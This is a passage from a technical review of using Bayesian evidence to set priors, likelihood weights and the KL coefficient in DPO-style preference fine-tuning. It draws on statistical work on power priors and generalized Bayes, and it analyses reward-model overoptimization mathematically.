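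They demonstrate this with a Gaussian process, a flexible method for fitting curves. When they let a small neural network set the center of the prior and trained the network by maximizing the evidence, the center followed the training points. Away from those points, the predictions were poor and overconfident. The Occam factor did not prevent this because it does not depend on where the prior is centered. Petrone and colleagues prove an extreme version of this result. If an analyst estimates both the center and the width of a single-peaked prior by maximizing the evidence, the width goes to zero and the center goes to the maximum-likelihood fit.

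DPO is partly protected from this failure because a zero-width prior centered on the reference model predicts even odds for every comparison, whichever model is the reference. The protection disappears if a developer keeps π_ref fixed but centers the prior on weights already tuned on the same comparisons. If 8 of 10 labels favor one answer, a zero-width prior at the maximum-likelihood gap has 6.9 times the evidence of one at the reference, while no prior centered on the reference has more than 2.2 times. The center should therefore come from data not used to compute the evidence. (This paragraph is a deduction from the definitions.)

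The number of adjustable widths also matters. Some formal guarantees on generalization improve as the evidence rises, but Lotfi and colleagues point out that they hold only for a prior fixed before anyone sees the data, so they don't justify choosing the prior by maximizing the evidence. In one such bound, comparing k priors adds log k to the complexity penalty, and searching over a continuous range removes the guarantee.

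That penalty grows with the number of settings chosen. Choosing one α from a grid of 20 values adds log 20, or 3 nats, while choosing separately for 200 layers adds about 600 nats. For 1,000 comparisons, no prior can improve on even odds by more than 693 nats in total, so under the bound, almost any gain from 200 separate widths could be overfitting. This is a worst-case calculation, and the layers may behave much better in practice, but it is still a good reason to group layers into a few blocks before setting their widths by maximizing the evidence.

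### Comparing different models

Developers may also want to use the evidence to choose between adapters of different rank, or between sets of layers to train. Lotfi and colleagues tested this kind of choice on 25 image classifiers of varying depth and width. They compared the networks' Laplace evidence with their test accuracy, giving every network the same fixed prior precision in each comparison. At a precision of 100, networks with higher evidence tended to be more accurate. At 0.1 and 0.001 the relationship was negative, so choosing by the evidence would have favored less accurate networks.

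The precision had little effect on test accuracy. It mainly changed the estimated evidence, and by different amounts for networks of different sizes. The Laplace approximation contributed to the problem by penalizing parameter count heavily, so these results do not show how the exact evidence would have ranked the networks.

When Lotfi and colleagues optimized one precision for each network, the correlation was still negative among the plain convolutional networks. It became positive only when they added residual networks, which have shortcuts between layers. Optimizing a separate precision for each layer gave a stronger positive correlation.

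For a developer tuning one model, this is mildly encouraging, because setting the precision is the part that helped. It also means comparing adapter ranks at one fixed α is unreliable. The developer should at least re-estimate α for each rank and check whether their order stays the same when α changes modestly.

### Conditioning on part of the data

If the early predictions cause the trouble, an obvious remedy is to leave them out. Lotfi and colleagues propose the conditional marginal likelihood,

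log p(D_m, …, D_n | D_1, …, D_(m−1)) = Σ_{i=m}^{n} log p(D_i | D_1, …, D_(i−1)).

The conditional marginal likelihood uses the first m − 1 data points to turn the prior into a posterior, then measures how well that posterior predicts the rest. The result depends on the order of the data, so it is also averaged over random orders. In the frequency example, conditioning on most of the data reversed the ranking of the models, with scores of 28.9 for the nine-frequency model and 11.5 for the three-frequency one.

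The conditional marginal likelihood also did better on the image classifiers, where it correlated positively with accuracy at both high and low prior precision. The largest convolutional networks, which were accurate but overconfident, were exceptions. Rescaling their confidence improved the match between the criterion and accuracy. Lotfi and colleagues also used each criterion to train neural-network features for Gaussian processes. The conditional version gave better predictions on small datasets, but the difference shrank as the datasets grew.

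Dropping the early terms weakens the penalty on wide priors. For ten comparisons split 6 to 4, the ordinary evidence falls toward zero as s increases. If the first five comparisons split 3 to 2 and the developer conditions on them, the score for an infinitely wide prior is still 76% of the score at s = 0, by direct calculation. Conditioning does not prevent collapse here, because the peak remains at s = 0, but it makes the score much less sensitive to the prior's width.

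Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge that optimizing the conditional score can still overfit, since the settings are tuned to the points it scores. If margins are linear, the conditional score cannot identify β separately from α either, because it is the difference between two log evidences that both depend on β and α only through β²/α.

Kirsch (2023), in *Bayesian Model Selection*, also objects that the conditional score averages predictions made at many stages of learning, each using the labels revealed so far. For a deployed model, only predictions made after seeing all the data matter. The conditional score and the quality of these final predictions agree with unlimited data. With limited data, a setting can start badly because its prior conflicts with the data and still end up best because its model is closer to the truth. Kirsch shows on a simple binary regression task that selecting by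 the conditional score can then favor the setting that generalizes worse, and adds that even a quite large dataset may be too small for the two measures to agree.

Suppose, for example, that a developer scores the last 20 comparisons under two prior widths. Under the narrow prior, the loss is 0.60 nats on every comparison. Under the wide prior, it falls steadily from 0.70 to 0.55. The totals are 12.0 and 12.5 nats, so the conditional score favors the narrow prior, even though the wide prior would predict the next comparison better.

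Kirsch's argument seems right for anyone whose goal is the final model. Moving m closer to n reduces the problem, but then fewer points contribute and the score becomes noisier. Leave-one-out cross-validation targets the final predictions directly. Lotfi and colleagues' own results also support this argument, since the ordinary validation score of predictions averaged over the posterior also tracked test accuracy. The conditional score still has an advantage when there are many hyperparameters, because a developer can optimize it by gradient ascent. For a single α, held-out loss is simpler, and the developer can plot it on successive blocks of comparisons to see whether the curves for two values of α cross.

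### Labels that repeat one another

The evidence calculation assumes that labels are independent given the model's parameters. Preference datasets often break this assumption. Several automated judges may share the same errors, one prompt may appear in dozens of comparisons, and a developer may expand a ranking of four answers into six comparisons, some of which follow from the others. The effect is clearest in the extreme case where judges always agree. The calculations here follow from the definitions and are not published results.

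Suppose n annotators compare answers A and B, k prefer A, and the dataset contains κ copies of every label. The counts become κn and κk, and the condition for the evidence to favor leaving the reference, (k − n/2)² > n/4, becomes

κ(k − n/2)² > n/4.

With 6 of 10 labels favoring A and one copy of each label, the left-hand side is 1 and the right-hand side is 2.5, so the estimated prior width is zero. With three copies of each label, the left-hand side rises to 3 and the estimated width becomes positive, even though the copies add no information about the two answers. The table shows the effect of adding more copies.

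| Copies of each label | Estimated prior width s | Fitted reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Unlimited | 0.41 | 0.41 |

With three copies the change is slight, and the evidence at its peak is only about 1% higher than at s = 0. With ten copies the fit keeps about three-quarters of the raw gap of 0.41. As the number of copies grows, the fit approaches the full gap, as if the developer knew for certain that 60% of people prefer A. Copying also produces more false alarms. Ten fair coin flips satisfy the original condition 34% of the time, but with three copies of each flip, any split other than 5 to 5 satisfies it, so the rate rises to 75%.

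The evidence alone doesn't show the problem. The calculation would be identical if 30 independent annotators had split 18 to 12, and the result would then be justified. The data-emphasized ELBO, which Harvey and colleagues use to counter underfitting, deliberately multiplies the likelihood in the same way, so it doesn't prevent the problem.

Most judges agree only partly. If the errors of κ judges on the same pair have correlation ρ, the variance of the total count is 1 + (κ − 1)ρ times what it would be with independent errors, so their κ labels are worth about κ / (1 + (κ − 1)ρ) independent ones. Suppose any two of three judges agree on 80% of the pairs where neither answer is better. Their errors then have a correlation of 0.6, and their three labels are worth about 1.4 independent ones. High agreement across all pairs is not enough to show that errors are correlated, because good judges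 also agree when one answer is clearly better.

A developer who knows how the labels were collected can correct the earlier check. Put the comparisons that may share errors, such as those from one prompt or those labeled by related judges, into the same group g, and require

‖Σ_i φ_i‖² > Σ_g ‖Σ_{i in g} φ_i‖².

The right-hand side is now the average result when a coin flip for each group determines whether all its labels are reversed or kept. If each group is a set of exact copies, κ² appears on both sides and cancels, which restores the original condition and its conclusion. The corrected check can only be used to decide whether there is reason to move away from the reference. Choosing α still requires removing the copies or giving each one less than full weight in the likelihood.

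### Signs to check before using an estimate

| Sign | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| α keeps growing with every update | Collapse onto the reference | Average over s, or use a prior on s that vanishes at zero |
| α keeps shrinking toward zero | Unanimous labels | Use a prior on s that also vanishes at infinity |
| A wider prior has lower evidence but better held-out loss | Poor early predictions, or one width for unlike layers | Choose by held-out loss, or give a few blocks of layers their own widths |
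| Evidence rises sharply after a change of prior center | A center fitted to the same comparisons | Center the prior on a model trained on other data |
| The ranking of adapter ranks changes with α | Sensitivity of the Laplace evidence to the prior | Re-estimate α for each rank and compare held-out loss |
| The gradient check passes for single labels but fails for groups | Repeated or correlated labels | Remove copies or reduce their weight |

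## How statisticians weigh prior data when the model is wrong

Labels from related judges should count for less than independent labels, but a developer still has to decide how much less. Statisticians have tested rules for two similar decisions. In clinical trials, they decide how much an earlier study should count when they analyze a new one, and in generalized Bayesian inference, they decide how much the data should count when the model is wrong.

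### The weight of an earlier trial

Suppose x₀ of n₀ patients recovered in an old trial and x of n recovered in a new one. The power prior raises the old trial's likelihood to a power δ between 0 and 1. (Here δ is a single number, not the parameter displacement of earlier sections.) An old patient counts as much as a new one when δ = 1, and the analysis ignores the old trial when δ = 0.

Gravestock and Held (2018), in *Power Priors Based on Multiple Historical Studies for Binary Outcomes*, choose δ by maximizing the evidence. With one old trial and a flat initial prior on the recovery rate θ, the weighted likelihood is proportional to

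θ^(δx₀) (1 − θ)^(δ(n₀ − x₀)).

Normalizing it gives a beta distribution with parameters a = 1 + δx₀ and b = 1 + δ(n₀ − x₀). The evidence for δ is the binomial probability of the new result, averaged over this distribution:

p(x | δ) = C(n, x) B(a + x, b + n − x) / B(a, b),

where B is the beta function and C(n, x) is the number of ways to choose x patients from n. This is the beta-binomial distribution.

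The denominator cannot be dropped because it changes with δ. *A Study on the Power Parameter in Power Prior Bayesian Analysis* (Han, Ye and Wang, 2022) shows that normalizing cancels any arbitrary constant in the old likelihood. Without normalizing, the constant would affect the choice of δ, much as a constant added to the rewards affected Z(β).

In Gravestock and Held's example, 65 of 100 patients in the new trial recover. If the old trial had exactly the same result, direct calculation gives the following evidence.

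| δ | New patients the old trial is worth | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.010 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.027 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 0.049 |
| 1 | 100 | 0.059 |
| 10 (not allowed) | 1,000 | 0.080 |
| Infinite (not allowed) | Unlimited | 0.083 |

The evidence keeps rising however large δ gets, because a result of 65 in 100 is most probable if the recovery rate is certain to be 0.65, and a larger δ concentrates the prior there. The old trial doesn't justify that certainty, but a single matching result gives no sign that the prior is too narrow. The estimate of δ is finite only because δ is capped at 1.

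Empirical Bayes often estimates the weight on prior data as exactly 0 or 1. Gravestock and Held applied it to an antibiotic trial that stopped early with 34 patients in its control arm, using three earlier trials for cure rates and two for mortality. When they estimated the weights jointly, one earlier trial for each outcome got a weight of 1 and the others got 0. They found that intermediate weights occur only for a narrow range of new results. They compared the method to "test-then-pool", in which an analyst tests whether two trials agree and then either merges them or ignores the old one.

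A normal model shows how often to expect this. Let the two trials' estimates differ by d, with standard errors σ₀ for the old trial and σ for the new one. Pawel, Aust and colleagues (2022), in *Power priors for replication studies*, show that d has variance σ² + σ₀²/δ under the power prior. The evidence peaks when this variance equals d², which gives

δ = σ₀² / (d² − σ²),

or δ = 1 if d² is at most σ² + σ₀². It follows that when both trials measure the same true effect, the estimate is exactly 1 in 68% of cases. Without the cap, it would be infinite in 52% of cases for trials of equal size.

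Pawel and colleagues use data from a psychology experiment that three other laboratories repeated. The original effect was 0.21, with a standard error of 0.05, and the replications found 0.09, 0.21 and 0.44. The formula above gives weights of 0.21, 1 and 0.05, respectively.

### Averaging over the weight

Averaging over the prior's width was a good remedy for collapse, and an analyst can likewise put a prior on δ, usually a beta distribution, instead of choosing one value. Pawel, Aust and colleagues (2023) prove in *Normalized power priors always discount historical data* that a beta prior never permits full pooling, even if the two datasets agree perfectly and are arbitrarily large.

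The normal model shows why. When the old and new estimates are identical, the evidence is proportional to 1/√(σ² + σ₀²/δ). If the new trial is much larger than the old one, σ² is negligible and the evidence is proportional to √δ, so full weight is only twice as well supported as a weight of one quarter. Multiplying a Beta(p, q) prior by √δ gives a Beta(p + ½, q) posterior, so a uniform prior with mean 0.5 becomes a posterior with mean 0.6. By contrast, a strong enough conflict between the estimates can push the posterior arbitrarily close to δ = 0.

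Pawel and colleagues suggest this is because the weight describes how much datasets differ. The relevant sample size is therefore the number of datasets, which is two no matter how many patients each trial has. They mention empirical Bayes as a practical way to allow full pooling, but it does so by estimating the weight as exactly 1 when the evidence barely distinguishes 1 from 0.5. *Eliciting prior information from clinical trials via calibrated Bayes factor* (2024) instead proposes using simulations to choose the prior on the weight.

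Simulations do not clearly favor either approach. With five historical trials, Gravestock and Held found that empirical Bayes worked much better than averaging over independent uniform priors on the weights. In *Comparison of Bayesian methods for extrapolation of treatment effects*, Fauvel, Tanniou and colleagues (2025) tested a wider range of methods on six case studies, most of which used adult trials to help analyze trials in children. No method was best on every criterion. When they compared settings with similar false-positive rates, methods with a weight fixed in advance estimated effects about as well as adaptive methods. Borrowing reduced the error when the true effects in the prior and new trials agreed. As those effects diverged, the benefit shrank and the reported intervals could miss the true effect far too often.

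### What plays the part of the earlier trial

The power prior applies directly if a developer has an old set of comparisons and a new one, perhaps from different annotation teams. The old comparisons are the historical data, and δ is the number of new comparisons each one counts as. But the initial prior cannot be flat. Han and colleagues show that in linear regression with unknown noise and a standard improper prior, the evidence exists only for δ above p/n₀, where p is the number of coefficients and n₀ the number of old observations, so the method cannot discount the old data below that limit, however badly they conflict with the new. An adapter has far more parameters than there are comparisons, so a flat prior would leave no usable δ. A Gaussian prior centered on the reference model avoids this, but δ then measures trust in the old annotators, and α and β still set the pull toward the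 reference.

Treating the reference model itself as the historical data is closer to the original question. The normal power prior has precision δ/σ₀², so δ acts like α measured in units of the old data's precision. But in DPO the reference model predicts even odds for every comparison, so it is not an earlier estimate of the same preferences. In a trial, capping δ at 1 means that an old patient cannot count for more than a new one. Nothing in DPO corresponds to δ = 1, so α has no such cap and can grow without bound when the evidence favors the reference.

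β also resembles δ, because the KL-regularized objective contains the term β E[log π_ref(y | x)]. β multiplies the reference policy's log-probabilities just as δ multiplies the old trial's log-likelihood. However, β multiplies the policy's entropy as well. Lowering δ makes a posterior wider, while lowering β concentrates the policy on the highest-reward answers.

### Why a wrong model calls for a smaller likelihood weight

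Generalized Bayes puts the power on the current data instead:

p_λ(w | D) ∝ p(D | w)^λ p(w),

where λ is the likelihood weight. λ = 1 gives the ordinary posterior, and a smaller λ makes the posterior wider and moves it toward the prior.

Wu and Martin (2020), in *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference*, explain why a wrong model might need λ below 1. With plenty of data, the posterior's width depends on the curvature of the model's log-likelihood, while the estimate's actual variation across datasets also depends on the variance of the log-likelihood's gradients. The width matches this variation when the model is right, but when the model is wrong, a 95% credible interval, which holds 95% of the posterior probability, can have coverage far below 95%. Coverage is the percentage of datasets in which the interval contains the best parameter value.

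Suppose a model assumes noise with standard deviation 1 but the true value is 2. A nominal 95% interval for the mean then covers the true mean only 67% of the time. Setting λ to the ratio of the assumed variance to the true one, here 0.25, restores the correct width.

This kind of error has no exact counterpart in a single preference label. A label with two possible values has variance p(1 − p), so if the predicted probability p is right, the variance is right too. The extra variation comes mainly from labels that share errors. In the earlier example of three judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.6, the three labels were worth about 1.4 independent ones, so λ should be about 0.45. (This and the next three paragraphs are deductions from the definitions.)

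λ affects the fitted model in the same way as the prior precision. The peak of the posterior depends on α and λ only through α/λ, so halving λ moves the model toward the reference exactly as doubling α would. With linear margins, the fitted reward depends on β²λ/α. A rule for λ can therefore correct the effective amount of data, but it leaves β as undetermined as before.

If the prior is over answers instead of parameters, λ is 1/β. But that posterior uses no observed data, so a rule that compares predictions with observations cannot be applied.

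The ordinary evidence cannot choose λ. Label probabilities never exceed one, so the average of p(D | w)^λ over the prior is always largest at λ = 0, where the analysis ignores the data. Renormalizing each label's probability does not help, because

σ(h)^λ / ( σ(h)^λ + σ(−h)^λ ) = σ(λh).

λ now rescales the margin, as β does, instead of discounting the data. Lee, Liu and Nicholls (2025), in *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian Inference*, likewise reject ordinary Bayesian inference for λ with a renormalized likelihood. They argue that the choice needs a separate criterion that reflects the purpose of the analysis.

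### SafeBayes

The SafeBayes algorithm, which Wu and Martin describe from work by Grünwald and van Ommen, uses sequential prediction. For each candidate λ between 0 and 1, it

1. computes the posterior from the first i − 1 data points,
2. finds the average log loss on point i over parameters drawn from that posterior, and
3. adds these losses over all i.

It then selects the λ with the smallest total.

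The SafeBayes criterion resembles the chain-rule form of the log evidence, but it averages the losses of individual parameter values, whereas the evidence averages their predictions and then takes the loss. Suppose half the posterior assigns probability 0.9 to the observed label and the other half assigns it 0.1. The averaged prediction is 0.5, with a loss of 0.69 nats, while the average of the two losses is 1.20 nats. SafeBayes therefore penalizes a posterior that predicts well only by mixing parameter values that disagree. Such mixing can occur when the model is wrong, and the posterior may then fail to settle on the best single parameter value.

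In preference fine-tuning, the algorithm would predict each comparison from the earlier ones. With 1,000 comparisons and ten candidate weights, that requires fitting 10,000 posteriors. In *Exploring Learning Rate Selection in Generalised Bayesian Inference using Posterior Predictive Checks*, Zafar and Nicholls (2024) consider this infeasible when each fit may take hours. Adding the comparisons in ten blocks would reduce the number to 100. Repeated labels are a more basic problem. If copies of one label fall on both sides of a split, the model predicts the later copy well because it was trained on the earlier one, which makes a large λ look better than it is. Keeping related labels in the same block prevents this.

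### Matching information

Holmes and Walker instead choose λ so that the expected information gain on real data equals what ordinary Bayes would gain if the model were true. They measure this gain as the squared difference between the gradients of the log posterior and the log prior, averaged over the prior. The gain is proportional to λ², so λ is the square root of ordinary Bayes's expected gain under the model divided by its expected gain under the real data distribution.

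The rule corrects too little in the noise example above. The needed value of λ is 0.25, but by direct calculation the rule gives 0.5 at best, and values close to 1 if the prior is very wide.

The rule has no effect on preference data when the margins are linear and the prior is symmetric and centered on the reference. The gradient then has the same average squared length whichever answer wins, so the two expectations are equal and λ is always 1, even if every label appears ten times. This is a deduction from the definitions, but Wu and Martin found something similar in their logistic regressions, where the average λ was between 0.999 and 1.004 in every setting.

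Lyddon, Holmes and Walker set λ so that the posterior matches the variation of estimates under a form of resampling. With one parameter, their λ is the curvature of the log-likelihood divided by the variance of its gradients, which gives the correct 0.25 in the noise example. A developer could adapt this to related labels by summing the gradients within each group before computing the variance. For the three judges, this gives 1/2.2, or about 0.45, which is the correct value. Without the grouping, λ would be about 1.

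### Calibrating credible sets

Syring and Martin's method, generalized posterior calibration, tunes λ directly for coverage. It resamples the dataset many times with replacement and computes a 95% credible set from each resample at the current λ. It then calculates the share of these sets that contain the estimate from the original data. It lowers λ to widen the sets if the share is below 95%, raises λ if the share is above 95%, and repeats the process until λ settles.

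With 200 resamples and ten updates, this requires computing 2,000 posteriors, far too many for a full language model. The method is practical for a reward model with a Bayesian final layer, such as the 512-parameter layer that Cercola and colleagues use. The developer would resample whole prompts or groups of judges, because resampling single labels would treat copied labels as independent.

Held-out coverage would be a natural check on the result. For each held-out pair, the developer would compute an interval for the share of annotators who prefer one answer, then see how often these intervals contain the share among fresh annotators. Each pair would need several new labels, because a single label can only give a share of 0 or 1, and the interval would have to allow for the sampling error in those labels. Coverage would check only the predictions for held-out pairs. A well-calibrated posterior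 can still go with a policy at any distance from the reference, depending on β.

### Wu and Martin's comparison

Wu and Martin tested the four rules on simulated data with known true values. For linear regression, they simulated 1,000 datasets per setting, with noise that depended on one of the predictors, although the model assumed constant noise. For logistic regression, they simulated 500 datasets in which the true response curve was not logistic, and estimated the improvement in a medical measure above which patients tend to say that a treatment worked. They then estimated the same threshold with a Gibbs posterior based on classification errors, which assumes no response curve. The table gives the average λ and the coverage of nominal 95% credible sets for the most severe model errors and 400 data points.

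| Rule | Linear regression | Logistic regression | Classification errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated credible sets | 0.53, 95% | 0.82, 24% | 0.23, 96% |
| SafeBayes | 0.78, 84% | 0.89, 29% | 0.97, 62% |
| Holmes and Walker | 0.89, 81% | 1.00, 23% | not applicable |
| Lyddon and colleagues | 1.25, 69% | 0.95, 24% | not applicable |

Calibration did best overall, which is unsurprising because it targets coverage. SafeBayes gave too large a weight in the linear regressions with severe errors, and more clearly so with the classification errors, where its average λ stayed between 0.95 and 0.99. Coverage there ranged from 59% to 83% and fell as the datasets grew. In the logistic regressions with the mildest error, however, SafeBayes gave the smallest weight of the four rules. The rule of Lyddon and colleagues was unreliable in small samples, with an average λ of 2.45 and 38% coverage for 100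 data points in the most severe linear regression. This matters for a developer considering the grouped version for a small preference dataset. When the errors were mild, all four rules usually worked about equally well.

The logistic regressions are closest to preference learning, because the Bradley–Terry model is a logistic regression. With the most severe error, coverage under calibration fell from 74% with 100 data points to 24% with 400. The posterior narrowed around the wrong threshold, and no choice of λ could move its center to the right one. The same would happen if the closest reward DPO can represent were poor, as in the example of Gopalan and colleagues.

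In the linear regressions, the posterior mean had almost the same error under all the rules, so λ mattered only for the posterior's width. A developer who deploys one fitted policy cares mainly about the posterior's center. With far more parameters than comparisons, λ would move the center too, but a value that gives good coverage may not give the best policy. Wu and Martin leave the question of prediction to later work.

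Zafar and Nicholls suggest a rule that takes less computation. They choose the smallest λ at which the log-likelihood of the real data still looks typical of data simulated from the fitted model. In their case study, a model of how word meanings change, the chosen λ improved prediction in every example. They call the work exploratory and say cases where the rule fails are easy to construct.

### Inferring the weight from held-out data

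Lee and colleagues compute a posterior for λ from held-out data. They fit the model to training data at each candidate λ, score the fit on a separate calibration set, and multiply the score by a prior on λ. They propose two scores. The product score multiplies the separate predictive probabilities of the calibration points and suits prediction. The pooled score is the joint probability of the whole calibration set and suits parameter estimation.

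The product score usually settles on one λ as the calibration set grows, but the pooled score leaves a spread of values however large the set becomes. Lee and colleagues point out that the pooled posterior is the same as the one used with power priors. When a power prior is used to combine two trials, the new trial gives only one observation of how far it differs from the old one. In the same way, all the calibration points in the pooled score together act as one observation of the best parameters, so the spread remains.

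Both scores can be best at λ = 0 when the training and calibration data conflict strongly. The product score can also be best at an infinite λ if the model assumes too much noise and the training estimate happens to be close to the truth. The best prediction then comes from the single best-fitting parameter value, with no posterior width. In experiments on simulated data, the resulting posteriors outperformed ordinary Bayesian inference, and in a large text-analysis problem the method's settings were optimal or nearly optimal.

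For preference data, the pooled score is Lotfi and colleagues' conditional marginal likelihood, with a weight on the comparisons used for conditioning. The product score avoids Kirsch's objection because all its predictions come after the same amount of training. It seems the better choice for a developer who has enough independent comparisons to hold some out. But each candidate λ needs its own training run, as in a sweep. With linear margins, neither score can separate β from α.

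## What the evidence can and cannot say about overoptimization

The evidence depends only on annotators' labels, which usually compare answers from an earlier model. It can correct a reward for label noise, but it provides little information about the errors behind overoptimization, which appear in answers that the policy comes to favor during training.

### How gold reward rises and falls

The classic measurements of overoptimization come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They labeled 100,000 pairs of answers by marking the one the gold model scored higher as preferred. They then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these pairs, optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter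 policy against each proxy, and scored the results with the gold model.

They optimized in two ways. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward, which they treat as a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n. Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. With d = √KL, the gold reward relative to the reference policy followed these curves:

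best-of-n: d (a − b d)

reinforcement learning: d (a − b log d)

The fitted coefficient a describes the early gain, and b describes how quickly errors in the proxy erode it; both values depend on the method. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n form using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and that form correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats.

Setting the slope of each curve to zero gives a peak at KL = (a/2b)² for best-of-n and at KL = exp(2a/b − 2) for reinforcement learning. If a = 1 and b = 0.4, the reinforcement learning peak is at 20 nats. Lowering b to 0.36 moves it to 35 nats, so the best distance from the reference is very sensitive to b. However, the curve is flat near its top, so a developer who stopped at 20 nats instead of 35 would lose only about 3% of the gold reward.

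When Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty, the gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved from the reference model. A stronger penalty acted much like early stopping, making training settle earlier on the same curve of gold reward against KL divergence. It raised the proxy reward at a given KL divergence but did not measurably raise the gold reward. They caution that this result may be sensitive to other hyperparameters. If it holds generally, the best β can only stop the policy near the curve's peak, and finding that peak requires b, which they estimated from gold scores.

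DPO has no separate proxy to exploit, but it produces similar curves. In their summarization experiments comparing DPO with IPO, Rafailov and colleagues used GPT-4's judgments in place of gold reward. Win rates rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the reference. The reinforcement-learning curve fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL, although a quadratic in d did about as well. With weak regularization, most runs performed best after a quarter of the data and then got worse. The smallest model (1 billion parameters) overoptimized almost immediately, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with IPO showed little or no decline.

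### The best case for shrinkage

Empirical Bayes can help most when the proxy's errors are pure noise. Let V be the gold reward and U = V + ε the proxy. Suppose that, over answers from the reference policy, V and ε are independent Gaussians with mean zero and variances σ_V² and σ_ε². The proxy then has variance σ_U² = σ_V² + σ_ε². Answers with proxy reward u have an average gold reward of λu, where

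λ = σ_V² / (σ_V² + σ_ε²).

(Here λ is a shrinkage factor, not the likelihood weight of the last section.)

A developer who wants to maximize E[V] − β KL but can observe only U should therefore use λU as the reward. The optimal policy is then proportional to π_ref exp(λU/β), which is the policy for the raw proxy U with β replaced by β/λ. For example, when 8 of 10 labels favored one answer, the evidence-based prior shrank the reward gap from 1.39 to 1.03, which has the same effect on the policy as raising β by 35%.

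To find the gold reward, note that reweighting a Gaussian by exp(U/β) moves its mean to σ_U²/β and leaves its variance unchanged. The KL divergence is then σ_U²/(2β²), so

proxy reward = σ_U √(2 KL) and gold reward = λ σ_U √(2 KL).

With σ_V² = 3 and σ_ε² = 1, λ is 0.75 and σ_U is 2. The table shows the results of optimizing the raw proxy.

| β | KL, nats | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
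| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| 0.25 | 32 | 16 | 12 |

At β = 1, shrinking the reward raises the effective β to 1.33. The policy then moves 1.1 nats from the reference model instead of 2, and its gold reward is 2.25 instead of 3. Its value on the objective E[V] − β KL rises from 1 to 1.125. This improvement is modest and comes from choosing a better point on the same curve of gold reward against KL.

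Under these assumptions, we can estimate λ from the evidence. If the proxy's variance is 4 and the number of labels implies an error variance of 1, subtracting as in the Gaussian means model gives an estimate of 3 for σ_V². A reward model trained with an evidence-based prior already shrinks its rewards, so applying λ would shrink them twice. In either case, the developer still has to supply β, because the evidence only corrects it for noise.

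It follows from this model's definitions that the gold reward keeps growing with √KL, so it never peaks and overoptimization does not occur. Gao and colleagues use the same shrinkage formula and reach the same conclusion. Since their measured gold reward did fall, they infer that the distribution of the errors was different from the model's or that something besides noise contributed.

The argument generalizes beyond Gaussian rewards. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) consider a proxy equal to the posterior mean of the gold reward given the comparisons. For any policy chosen using those comparisons, the expected gold reward equals the expected proxy reward. A correct posterior mean therefore does not overestimate the gold reward on average, however hard the policy optimizes it. If gold reward falls while the proxy rises, the prior or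 the likelihood was wrong, or the developer optimized something other than the posterior mean.

### How the safe distance depends on the amount of data

Even a perfect Bayesian analysis cannot extract more from the labels than they contain. In Aouad and colleagues' model, each possible answer has an independent Gaussian gold reward with standard deviation σ. A policy within K nats of the reference, chosen using M comparisons, can gain at most

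σ √( 2 min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } ),

where p is the chance that any given answer is a candidate for a new prompt. The first limit comes from the divergence budget, as in the Gaussian calculation. The second holds because an answer outside the comparisons has an average reward whatever the labels are, so the policy can do no better than pick the best of at most 2M compared answers.

They conclude that K should grow in proportion to log(pM). A smaller budget wastes information in the labels, and a larger one risks overoptimization without raising the bound. If p is close to one, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 about doubles the right budget. In the Gaussian model β equals σ_U/√(2K), so this calls for lowering β by only about 30%. (The conversion to β is a derivation from the two formulas.)

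Aouad and colleagues tested how peak reward depends on the number of labels, M, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They chose the best n for each proxy, up to 8,192, and measured the gold reward at that n. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(log M), the predicted form, explained 99.2% of the variation in peak reward, compared with 80.3% for a line in √M and 57.1% for a line in M. A line in log M explained 99.0%, and it fit slightly better than the predicted form when the labels were noisy. The experiment therefore strongly supports slow growth with the number of labels, but gives weaker support for the square root.

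The rule describes how a good budget changes with M, but not how large that budget should be, which depends on p and on how well the proxy generalizes. Gao and colleagues also found that more data improved gold reward, though there was almost no benefit below about 2,000 comparisons. Using four times as much data helped substantially, but training for four passes over the same data made no difference.

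### Errors on unusual answers

A proxy can be accurate on typical answers and very inaccurate on rare ones. Suppose that 99% of the reference policy's answers are ordinary. Their gold rewards follow a Gaussian with variance 1, and the proxy measures them perfectly. The other 1% are unusual answers whose gold reward is always 0 but whose proxy reward is noise with variance 9. Direct calculation gives the following results.

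| β | KL, nats | Share of unusual answers | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.16 | 3% | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| 1.15 | 1.2 | 17% | 2.1 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 2.9 | 36% | 3.8 | 0.64 |
| 0.8 | 9.5 | 84% | 9.6 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 22.6 | 100% | 18.0 | 0.00 |

The gold reward now peaks near β = 1.15. Below that, the answers with the highest proxy rewards are increasingly unusual, and the policy produces them in place of good ordinary answers.

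A single shrinkage factor hardly helps. For answers from the reference policy, the best factor is 0.92, because unusual answers are too rare to affect it much. It would raise β from 0.8 to 0.87, where the gold reward is 0.39, still far below the peak. If annotators compare random pairs of answers from the reference, 98% of the pairs contain no unusual answer, so the evidence would be almost the same with or without the errors that determine the best β.

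Recent experiments with language models as judges point to the same limitation. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained story-writing policies with online DPO, in which a judge model labels fresh answers from the current policy. The gold evaluator was a 32-billion-parameter model trained on story rankings inferred from Reddit votes. Training raised the agreement between this evaluator and a 4-billion-parameter judge, which reasoned before each verdict, from 60.0% to 83.2% on a fixed set of stories. A policy trained with this judge reached a gold rating of 803 Elo points but fell to 501 by step 460. At that step, a policy trained with the untrained judge was at 542.

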